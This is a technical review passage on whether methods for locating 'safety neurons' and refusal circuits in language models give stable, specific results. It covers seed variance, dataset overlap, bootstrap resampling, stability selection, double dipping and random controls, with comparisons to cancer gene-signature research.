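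Geneticists still disagree somewhat about the best remedy. A mixed model keeps the individual cells and adds a term for the donor, like *u* in the formula above. *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* (Murphy and Skene, 2022) reran the comparison by Zimmerman and colleagues and found that pseudobulk did better than mixed models. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, which compared 18 methods, also found that pseudobulk did better, although both approaches greatly reduced false positives.

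The simple version also works well for language models. For each neuron, a researcher averages the difference over all prompts within a pair, then tests these averages, one per pair. Averaging loses little if the same prompts are used for every pair.

### Five seeds of the same recipe

Chen and colleagues trained five SFT and five DPO models with different seeds and identified the safety neurons again each time. The overlap between the resulting lists of neurons and their rank correlation were both above 95%. They also repeated the patching with all five seeds and concluded that training randomness hardly matters.

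This is more replication than most localization studies offer, and it rules out the possibility that the 20,000 neurons are an accident of the order in which one model saw its training examples. The test is fairly mild, though, because (IA)³ normally starts with every multiplier at 1, so a new seed changes little besides that order. Other tuning methods start from random values, and full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the neurons they identify may vary more between seeds.

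All five runs share a base model, a dataset and a recipe, so their agreement may partly reflect activation sizes inherited from the base model. Comparing the multipliers across seeds would show how much of the agreement comes from this. If DPO raises a neuron's multiplier by a similar percentage in all five runs, training affects that neuron consistently, whatever its usual activation. If the percentage changes vary in size and sign but the neuron still ranks high in every run, its rank comes mostly from the base model.

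The five-seed result also gives a baseline for the helpfulness comparison. Two safety runs share at least 19,000 of their 20,000 neurons, while the safety and helpfulness lists share about 15,000. Random variation in training can't explain a gap that large, so the selection of around 4,000 neurons seems to depend on the preference data or the scoring prompts.

Chen and colleagues infer from the stability of the lists that safety neurons are "prevalent in the pre-trained base models". Five runs from one base model can't test this, because a property specific to that model would appear in all five. Testing it would require several base models from separate pretraining runs.

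### How much fine-tuning seeds change behavior

Few studies measure how much individual neurons vary between seeds, but several measure how much behavior varies. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each tuned model fulfilled. In the comparison with the largest gap, the model fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The usual effect of the training seed is smaller, because this was the largest of many gaps and the models' random sampling of answers also added variation.

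Other studies found less variation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the success rate of harmful requests had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three refusal-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, and the refusal rate for harmless requests by at most 8 points. Changing the training data had much larger effects, so two seeds were enough to support the main conclusion but not the small differences between recipes.

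The risk is greatest when the effect under study is small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing ways to train a model to reason in Greek. They then trained one configuration three times and changed only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any difference they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability, they calculate that each recipe needs about

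$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, that means 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one. Three runs say little about σ itself, however, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The same three models barely differed in some properties. All three reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A researcher therefore can't use the seed variance of one outcome as an estimate for another. For example, a stable refusal rate doesn't imply that the same neurons produce the refusals, or vice versa.

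### Replicates across pretraining runs

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) also studied replicates of the base model. The researchers started with 75 public base models of one billion parameters each, trained on 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds per dataset. Each base model received the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. The researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, and correlated these rates between models after correcting for sampling noise.

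| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Reordering the safety examples hardly changed which prompts a model refused, whereas repeating pretraining changed this considerably. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. The second row comes from one data collection, on which Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining with the original seed. The new runs diverged because of tiny differences in how the hardware carried out its calculations. A replicate is therefore a separate training run, and changing the seed is just a convenient way to get one.

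For the average rate of non-refusal, the pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models, the base model within a data collection explained 32%, and the order of safety examples explained 19%. These shares are uncertain; the first could be from 12% to 70%. Estimating a data collection's average from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models, each safety-trained once, reduced it to 1.99. Based on the same variance shares, three separate safety-training runs on a single base model would reduce it only to about 3.0, and no number of runs would get it below about 2.7. The five seeds of Chen and colleagues are repeated safety-training runs of this kind, which take less compute than training new base models.

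The judge model in this study missed many refusals. Correcting for its errors lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28% but barely changed the correlations. All the models are small and come from one family, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

The refusal directions of two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 when the models came from the same pretraining run and −0.021 when they came from different runs. The near-zero similarity between runs doesn't show that they refuse in different ways, because networks that start from different random weights have no common numbering of neurons or axes. Neuron 500 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. For the same reason, researchers can't count the safety neurons that two pretraining runs have in common, but they can compare the fraction of neurons selected, their layers, their responses to the same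 prompts, and the effects of patching.

Replicates can also share the same error. Chang and colleagues computed a "harm direction" for each of the 75 base models after safety training by comparing activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. In 21 of the 25 data collections, separate pretraining runs agreed on how strongly each prompt expressed this direction, with correlations of about 0.99. The other four each contained one run that disagreed with the rest. In the 71 agreeing runs, the last token alone explained 97% to 99% of the variation between prompts in this measure. Of the harmful instructions used to find the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The direction therefore probably measured mostly how a sentence ended, and nearly every run reproduced the error because all of them used the same instructions.

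Pretraining replicates require a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each of ten pretraining runs for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. They have released their own safety-tuned models, and the matching base models are public, so a researcher could compute change scores for many base and safety-tuned pairs without new pretraining. The two models in each pair would still differ in everything else that post-training adds.

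## Whether different datasets and methods select the same components

Repeating a search for safety components with new prompts takes far less compute than retraining the models. A method that finds the parts that produce refusal in general should select roughly the same parts when given two different sets of harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested four methods this way and concluded that none reliably identifies a stable safety region. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of about 90% in a similar test of another method. Part of the disagreement disappears when both results are put on the same scale.

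### Four methods and ten datasets

The first method scores individual weights with one of two formulas. SNIP measures how much a weight matters to the model's loss when it refuses, and Wanda measures how much the weight matters to the output. Both keep the top few percent of each weight matrix. SafeNeuron removes one neuron at a time, measures how much the model's internal representation of a harmful query changes, and keeps the neurons that rank near the top for every query. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter that makes a base model safer, strengthens the effect by extrapolation, and keeps the adapter's largest entries. SafeLayer looks for consecutive layers.

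Only NLSR involves a second model. Its adapter encodes the difference between the base model and a safer version of it, so picking the adapter's largest entries resembles ranking components by how much they changed. The other three methods examine a single chat model, and their results apply to change scores only by analogy.

For the first three methods, Li and colleagues used the harmful prompts from the original paper and nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful topics. Each sample had 128 prompts for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. Each method produced ten lists of components per model. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. They also ran each method on ordinary instructions and removed the components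 it selected there from all ten lists. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds.

| Method | Component | IoU of ten lists | IoU after removing components selected on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Adapter entry | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
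| NLSR, Mistral-7B | Adapter entry | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The result for NLSR on Mistral-7B may partly reflect how LoRA stores updates. An adapter consists of two matrices whose product is the update, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in nearly the same way even though different entries are large in their adapters. Comparing the products would show whether this happened.

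The last column reveals what the stable part of each list consists of. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Let *r* be the number of removed neurons that had been on all ten lists, as a share of the neurons on any list. If the removal affected no others, then

$$\frac{0.62 - r}{1 - r} = 0.16,$$

which gives *r* = 0.55, or 88% of the neurons common to all ten lists. If the removal also took neurons that were on only some of the lists, the share is even higher. At least 88% of the neurons that SafeNeuron found with every harmful dataset therefore also rank high on ordinary instructions. The same calculation gives at least 66% for Wanda and 39% for SNIP on this model when all lists contain the top 1% of weights. Refusal may still depend on these components, but they fail the requirement of specificity.

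SafeLayer works in two steps, and only the first gave consistent results across datasets. The first step compares activations layer by layer to find where the model begins to treat harmful and ordinary prompts differently, and Li and colleagues got similar curves with all ten datasets. The second step sets the exact boundaries of the safety layers by scaling the weights in a run of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used keywords and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. Neither reproduced the original refusal count for the unmodified Llama 2 model. The upper boundary also varied with the set of questions. Refusals peaked when the run of layers ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3.

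### What an IoU of 0.29 means

Suppose two lists each contain a random share *q* of all components. A share *q*² of the components is then on both lists and 2*q* − *q*² on at least one, so the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

For lists with 5% of all components, this is 0.026, and for lists with 20%, it is 0.11. For ten random lists of either size, it is practically zero, so even the lowest values in the table are far above chance.

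Li and colleagues write that a perfect method would reach an IoU of exactly 1. But a ten-way IoU falls well below 1 even when the lists mostly agree, because one list without a component is enough to exclude it from the intersection. Suppose that 80% of every list is the same and the other 20% is unique to that list. The IoU of *n* such lists is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,n},$$

which is 0.67 for two lists, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. A declining IoU is therefore no evidence against a stable core.

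One can also work backward from an observed value, such as the 0.29 for SNIP on Llama-2-7B. Let all ten lists have the same length, let *c* be the share of each list that appears on all ten, and let every other component appear on exactly *m* lists. The non-core entries make up 10(1 − *c*) list lengths in total, but they represent only 10(1 − *c*)/*m* list lengths of different components. This gives

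$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)/m}, \qquad c = \frac{10\,\mathrm{IoU}}{10\,\mathrm{IoU} + m(1 - \mathrm{IoU})}.$$

On average, two lists share *c* + (1 − *c*)(*m* − 1)/9 of their entries, from which the pairwise IoU follows. An IoU of 0.29 is compatible with very different patterns:

| How the ten lists differ | Share of each list that is on all ten | IoU of two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Each non-core component is on one list | 80% | 0.67 |
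| Each non-core component is on four lists | 51% | 0.50 |
| Nine lists are identical and one differs | 45% | 1.00, or 0.29 with the odd one |
| Each non-core component is on nine lists | 31% | 0.86 |

The always-selected core could thus be anywhere from 31% to 80% of each list. Pairwise values narrow this range. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, after removing neurons selected on ordinary instructions, Li and colleagues found that the dataset from the original paper was an outlier. Every pair that included it had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than any other pair. Adding this dataset last reduced the overall IoU by 23.7%, compared with 3.3% for one of the nine similar datasets. But the outlier explains only part of the disagreement. If the 23.7% is a relative reduction, the other nine datasets had an overall IoU of about 0.25, compared with 0.19 for all ten.

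The topic of the prompts also matters for some methods. Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, and measured how similar the datasets were in meaning. For SNIP and Wanda, more similar datasets led to more similar lists of components, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda figures are imprecise because they rest on five datasets, whose ten pairs aren't independent.

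A further test would be to use more prompts. Larger samples should make the lists more similar if they differ because 128 prompts are too few to estimate the scores precisely, but not if they differ because the datasets activate different parts of the model.

### Why NeST found more agreement

Behrouzi and colleagues wanted to make models safer by retraining only a few neurons. To choose them, they recorded each MLP neuron's highest activation on every prompt and trained a linear classifier in each layer to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. They kept neurons whose classifier weight was positive and, in their main setting, more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. The sets of neurons selected using two different harmful datasets had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.902 across ten models, and the IoU exceeded 0.9 in six of those models.

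This is a pairwise IoU, so it isn't directly comparable with the ten-way values of Li and colleagues. Two equally long lists with an IoU of 0.90 share about 95% of their entries. By the same reasoning as above, ten lists with this much overlap between every pair would have a ten-way IoU between 0.51 and 0.83. All of Wanda's results and SafeNeuron's results for three of four models fall in that range, so the two studies may not disagree about these methods.

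The results for SNIP, and all those after removing components selected on ordinary instructions, are still clearly lower. One reason may be that Behrouzi and colleagues varied less, changing the harmful prompts but keeping the benign ones, which came from a collection of reasoning questions. A neuron that responds more to everyday wording than to academic questions could help the classifier with either harmful dataset. Behrouzi and colleagues see the high overlap as a sign that the neurons respond to harm in general, but it could also come from the shared benign prompts. Repeating the comparison with new benign prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

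They also kept the classifier's settings fixed. In a separate test, they changed only the classifier's random seed, and the average IoU was 0.768, with a low of 0.633 for Qwen2.5-7B. A new seed therefore changed the selection more than a new set of harmful prompts did. A classifier with thousands of inputs can often separate the same prompts in many ways, and its random starting weights influence which one it learns. If the runs on the two datasets started from the same weights, as the fixed settings suggest, some of their agreement comes from that shared start. Changing both the seed and the harmful prompts would probably give an IoU below 0.77.

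The selection rules also differ. SNIP and Wanda select a fixed share of every weight matrix even if only a few weights matter, so the rest of the selected weights may be mostly noise. SafeNeuron requires a neuron to rank high on all 200 queries, so a single unusual query can exclude it. A cutoff at three standard deviations keeps only extreme neurons, which small changes in the data are less likely to move across the cutoff.

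The measured overlap also depends on the size of the components compared. Because each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights in each of the matrices that feed it, two lists of weights could come from the same neurons and still have few weights in common. Li and colleagues could check this by counting how many of each neuron's weights are on each list and comparing the counts.

High overlap between datasets also doesn't show that the selected components produce refusal. A change score would probably give high overlap anyway, because a neuron with large activations on one set of harmful prompts usually has large activations on another.

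### Resampling the data behind a circuit

Researchers can use the *bootstrap* to measure stability without a second dataset. A program draws examples at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the same size. Some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on many such datasets and compare the results.

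Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits overlap when the data changes. They tested three small language models on picking the right name, matching a verb to its noun, and choosing a later year, with 100 resamples for each model and task. Pairs of circuits from resampled data had an average IoU (intersection over union) of 0.561. Two equally large circuits with that IoU share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

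Resampling the same data changed the circuits more than generating new data did, which is surprising because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two independent datasets of the same size. The datasets may have had different sizes, and the average for paraphrased prompts leaves out the verb task, so the three figures are not a reliable ranking of what affects circuits most.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, one variant of the scoring formula produced a circuit for the name task that had an IoU of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But both circuits were tiny, with nine connections in one and six in the other, and they shared one connection. In the task with years, another variant's circuit had an IoU of 0.086 with the typical circuit. These circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their IoU couldn't have exceeded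 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Researchers should report list sizes alongside any IoU.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to variation in the scores. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each connection on each prompt, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Circuits can still change considerably, because many connections may have scores within 10% of the cutoff.

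Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This standard allows far fewer changes in a short list. A circuit with ten connections fails if two of them are replaced, since the IoU drops to 8/12, or 0.67. In a list of 20,000 neurons, about 2,200 could be replaced before the IoU fell to 0.8.

### Unstable lists with a real signal

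In a more extreme case of disagreement, two groups of cancer researchers each published a list of about 70 genes whose activity had some value in predicting whether breast cancer would spread. Only three genes were on both lists. Liat Ein-Dor, Or Zuk and Eytan Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer*, calculated that each study would need several thousand patients for two such lists to share half their genes. Studies at the time had far fewer.

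The lists disagreed even though the signal was real, because too many genes carried it. Genes involved in the same process, such as cell division, become more or less active together. If that process affects the outcome, hundreds of genes correlate with the outcome almost equally well. With 100 patients, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so two genes with true correlations of 0.30 and 0.28 will often appear in the wrong order, and which of them makes the top 70 depends on chance.

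The same can happen with neurons that respond to the same signal. Suppose 2,000 neurons contribute equally to refusal, and a method lists the 1,000 with the highest estimated scores. If the errors in the scores are independent across lists, two lists share about 500 neurons and have an IoU of 0.33. With ten lists, each neuron has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing on all ten, so the lists have about two neurons in common and an IoU of about 0.001. The false discovery rate is still zero, because every listed neuron contributes to refusal.

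Refusal could therefore have a location in the model even when overlap is low. But low overlap does show that a researcher can't treat one list as *the* safety neurons, for instance by freezing them and assuming that nothing else matters. Li and colleagues similarly describe their results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, without denying that the methods work in particular settings.

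### Stable directions from changing parts

If many components carry the same signal, their combined effect may be more stable than the list of selected components. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. The method searches for learned features that are active together in successive layers and point in similar directions, and each link between them is called an edge. It then averages the directions of the linked features in each layer and adds the result to the model's activations to change its behavior.

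One study repeated the search in Gemma-2-2B with two random draws of example prompts. For toxic language, the edges selected in the two draws had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.77, and the averaged directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the IoU was 0.58 and the cosine similarity was 0.97. The effect on behavior hardly changed between draws.

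Two draws are very few, and another test in the same study gave a less favorable result. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the sycophantic prompts but replaced the comparison prompts with an independent sample of the same kind, the cosine similarity with the original direction fell to 0.45 and the effect on sycophancy was a fifth as large. Averages can also look alike because all the directions in a dictionary have something in common. Averaging randomly chosen features would show how much similarity to expect from that alone.

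Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task that required two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. Intervention experiments could test whether different sets of safety neurons are similarly interchangeable.

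### Stability selection

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Statisticians have a formal version of this idea, *stability selection*, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the selection method on it and record which components it selects.
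3. Repeat this about a hundred times.
4. Keep the components that appear in at least a share π of the runs, such as 90%.

Under certain assumptions, the procedure limits the expected number of false findings *V*. If there are *p* components and each run selects *k* of them on average, then for any π above one half

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{k^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

For the 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, with π = 0.9, the limit is about 1,420 false findings when each run selects 20,000 neurons and about 14 when each run selects 2,000. The limit drops this much because an irrelevant neuron is unlikely to appear on a short list repeatedly by chance.

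One assumption of stability selection is that all irrelevant components are equally likely to be selected. Ranking by raw change score probably violates this assumption, because an irrelevant neuron with very large activations may be selected in every run. Stability selection would then keep that neuron with high confidence, unless the researcher first divides the scores by activation size.

Stability selection can also discard correct findings. In the example with 2,000 equally important neurons, each appears in about half the runs, so none reaches 90%. Grouping neurons with similar activations and selecting whole groups would reduce this problem. A researcher who gets an empty list should check for groups of interchangeable neurons before concluding there is no signal.

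*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a related procedure with a different guarantee. In their main experiments on image models, the researchers delete each example with 60% probability, rerun the search 1,000 times, and keep a component only if they are confident that its selection probability exceeds 95%. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, their circuits were about half as large as ordinary ones and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. Circuits found on other image collections generally overlapped more with their ImageNet counterparts than ordinary circuits did. The researchers compared overlap at the circuit size where their method had its largest accuracy advantage, so the comparison may overstate the benefit.

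The guarantee is that a component's status stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, and with these settings *r* is 1. A certificate for one changed prompt gives little evidence about whether the status would hold on a dataset from another source, like the outlier in the study by Li and colleagues. Resampling prompts also doesn't account for differences between training runs.

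## Testing selected components by intervention

A good way for researchers to answer doubts about thresholds, seeds and overlap is to show that changing the selected components changes refusal. They can then argue that the selection worked, whatever method produced it. Many localization studies rely on this argument. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), such a check is reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show whether the behavior could change without editing that component, or whether editing a different one would work better.

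The reply combines four claims that need different experiments.

| Claim about a set of components | Experiment | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the set is enough to produce refusal | Copy the set from the safety-tuned model into the unaligned one | The unaligned model refuses no more than before |
| Necessity: refusal depends on the set | Disable the set in the safety-tuned model | The model still refuses |
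| Specificity: the set serves refusal and little else | Do either of these and also measure other abilities | Other abilities change about as much |
| Uniqueness: no other set would do | Exclude the set and repeat the search | A second set works as well |

Chen and colleagues' dynamic activation patching tests whether the selected neurons are sufficient for safe behavior. The safety-tuned model keeps all its neurons throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the model's refusals depend on the 20,000 selected ones.

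### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

*Double dipping* means using the same data to choose a component and to measure its effect. Every measured effect includes some error, and choosing the largest favors components whose error happened to be positive. If seven components have the same true effect, the largest measured effect will exceed it by about 1.35 standard errors on average. With 352,256 neurons, the average excess is more than 4.5 standard errors.

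In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights from safety-tuned models into their unaligned counterparts. One pair consisted of the safety-tuned RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it came from. They divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and transplanted one block at a time. The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts each resulting model refused.

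| Prompts | Layers 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | All MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 27 |

Zong and colleagues then built up combinations by repeatedly adding the block that increased refusals most, and reported the results on the same prompts they had used to choose the blocks. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, three for each pair of models. But they never led by more than one refusal, and two of the searches were ties that Zong and colleagues broke by counting other safe answers. On TwinPrompt, the average block caused 3.6 refusals. If all seven blocks were equally good, the best would still reach about six by chance, and the observed maximum is seven.

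Layers 8–11 came first six times, which would be very unlikely if all the blocks were equally good, so this is better evidence than any of the margins. They came first again on a new set of 100 prompts, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20–23. These layers may matter somewhat more than the others, but the evidence for a sharp concentration is weak.

Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the safety-tuned model refused and the unaligned model answered. Both models choose their words partly at random, so the unaligned model may still refuse some of these prompts in later runs. If it refuses a prompt 10% of the time, that prompt will usually pass the filter, and the refusal rate will still be 10% afterward. That rate would give about three refusals in 30 without any transplant, and five of the seven blocks had exactly three on SGXSTest. Running the unmodified model again on the selected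 prompts would provide the missing baseline. The 100 new prompts don't solve this problem because they passed through the same filter.

Testing on separate prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids double dipping. Separate test data made a large difference when cancer researchers used a program to search for gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity predicts how patients will fare. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* reports that, in the patients used for the search, some signatures separated groups whose risk differed by a factor of more than 20. The same signatures were useless in other groups of patients.

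A few held-out datasets may not be enough when researchers test very many candidates. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in each of three patient groups, but none did in a fourth after correction for multiple testing. If researchers search millions of candidates and keep those that pass three tests, the tests become part of the selection.

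### Why one random control is too few

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't show whether other components would have had the same effect. For that, researchers need matched random controls, and many studies use only one. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched two base models and an instruction-tuned Mistral for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by itself. The selected sets contained about 1% of the MLP neurons or less. They disabled each set and, for comparison, one random set with the same number of neurons from each weight matrix. They then tested the models on 159 harmful prompts not used in the search.

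| Model | Measure | Intact | Selected set disabled | Random set disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| | Harmful answers | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| | Harmful answers | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| | Harmful answers | 42% | 88% | 35% |

In Qwen, disabling the random set produced 64% of the drop in refusals and 56% of the rise in harmful answers that disabling the selected neurons did. Many other sets of that size may therefore produce much of the effect that Yu and colleagues found. In Mistral, disabling the random set slightly increased refusals, but the choice of prompts could explain the increase. In Llama, it reduced refusals but hardly changed the number of harmful answers, so a study that measured only refusals would overstate the loss of safety.

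Each model was tested with only one random set of neurons, so Qwen's 23% could be unusually high or low. Without assumptions about how the controls' effects are distributed, one control per model can't give a p-value below 1/2 for a single model or 1/8 for all three together. Luck is an unlikely explanation because all three models lost nearly all their refusals, but it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the selected neurons. The random sets also weren't matched for activation size, so the selected neurons may have had a larger effect because they are more active.

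*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how much random controls can vary. Xu disabled attention heads in three models and measured how often the models correctly repeated a token from earlier in the text. The intact Pythia 1B was right 4% of the time. Disabling one random set of heads raised this to 36%, which Xu could not explain. Across eight other random sets matched in the same way, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%.

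In OLMo 1B, by contrast, all the random sets gave between 0.75% and 1.95%, so one would have been enough. Xu recommends at least five random sets when the first has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when its effect is small. But a small effect from one set doesn't rule out a large effect from the next. In Pythia 1B, the first set could have given close to 4%, and a researcher who stopped there would have missed that some other sets nearly abolished the ability and others multiplied it.

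A second experiment in *SafeEvo* used more controls. Yu and colleagues safety-trained the models but updated only the selected neurons or only a random set of the same size. Averaged over four training seeds each, Llama gave harmful answers to 5.5% of prompts with the selected neurons and 20.3% with random ones. The worst of the four runs with selected neurons (8.8%) was better than the best of 18 random runs (11.3%). The averages were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral.

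The published confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models, but they account only for variation between prompts. Treating each training run as one observation gives p-values of about 0.01 for Llama, 0.05 for Qwen and 0.13 for Mistral. Even where the selected neurons have an advantage, training random neurons can also make a model much safer. In a single DPO run on Qwen, harmful answers to the same prompts fell from 34% to zero whether training updated only the selected neurons, only random neurons or the whole network.

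### Most random gene signatures predict cancer outcomes

Biologists once made a similar argument from successful prediction. A team would find genes linked to some mechanism, such as wound healing, show that their activity predicted survival in breast cancer, and conclude that the mechanism drives the disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning with gene sets that should have been irrelevant to the disease. Genes linked to laughter after a meal predicted survival in 295 patients, as did genes from the brains of mice that had lost fights.

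"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random sets at predicting patient outcome, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome at p < 0.05.

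The common cause was cell division. Tumors with many dividing cells tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of measured genes correlated with an index of cell division. Almost any large set of genes therefore carries some of this information. Adjusting for the index removed nearly all of the signatures' predictive power. Deleting the known cell division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because so many other genes vary with them.

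The paper on HER2+ breast cancer objected that Venet and colleagues had tested the irrelevant signatures on only one group of patients, and that a random signature would fail in others. But Venet and colleagues repeated their main analysis in a second group and got nearly the same ranking of the published signatures, with a correlation of at least 0.97. Held-out data reveal signatures that fit the noise in one dataset, but detecting a signature that works through a cause present in every dataset requires a comparison with random sets.

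In a language model, the common cause could be the general ability to follow instructions or write coherent answers, which disabling thousands of neurons may weaken. Removing obvious grammar neurons from the list would probably not be enough, for the same reason that removing cell division genes was not enough. A better test would compare the selected set with random sets that do equal damage to general ability, and check whether disabling the selected set reduces refusal more.

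### Giving random components an equal chance

A random control can also look weak because researchers designed the intervention for the selected components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied this using truthfulness rather than refusal. They started with an established method that selects the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. The method then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, equal to the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

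With this method, intervening on the selected heads made answers more truthful, while intervening on 16 random sets of heads often had no noticeable effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference). But the same activations determined the choice of heads and the vectors. A head that separates true and false answers poorly also gets a poor vector, so the random heads were at a disadvantage.

Wang and Veitch then used preference training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as training across all heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Without that comparison, the result for the selected heads would have looked like excellent evidence for the location. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as training across all heads, though none of the five had stood out in the original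 selection.

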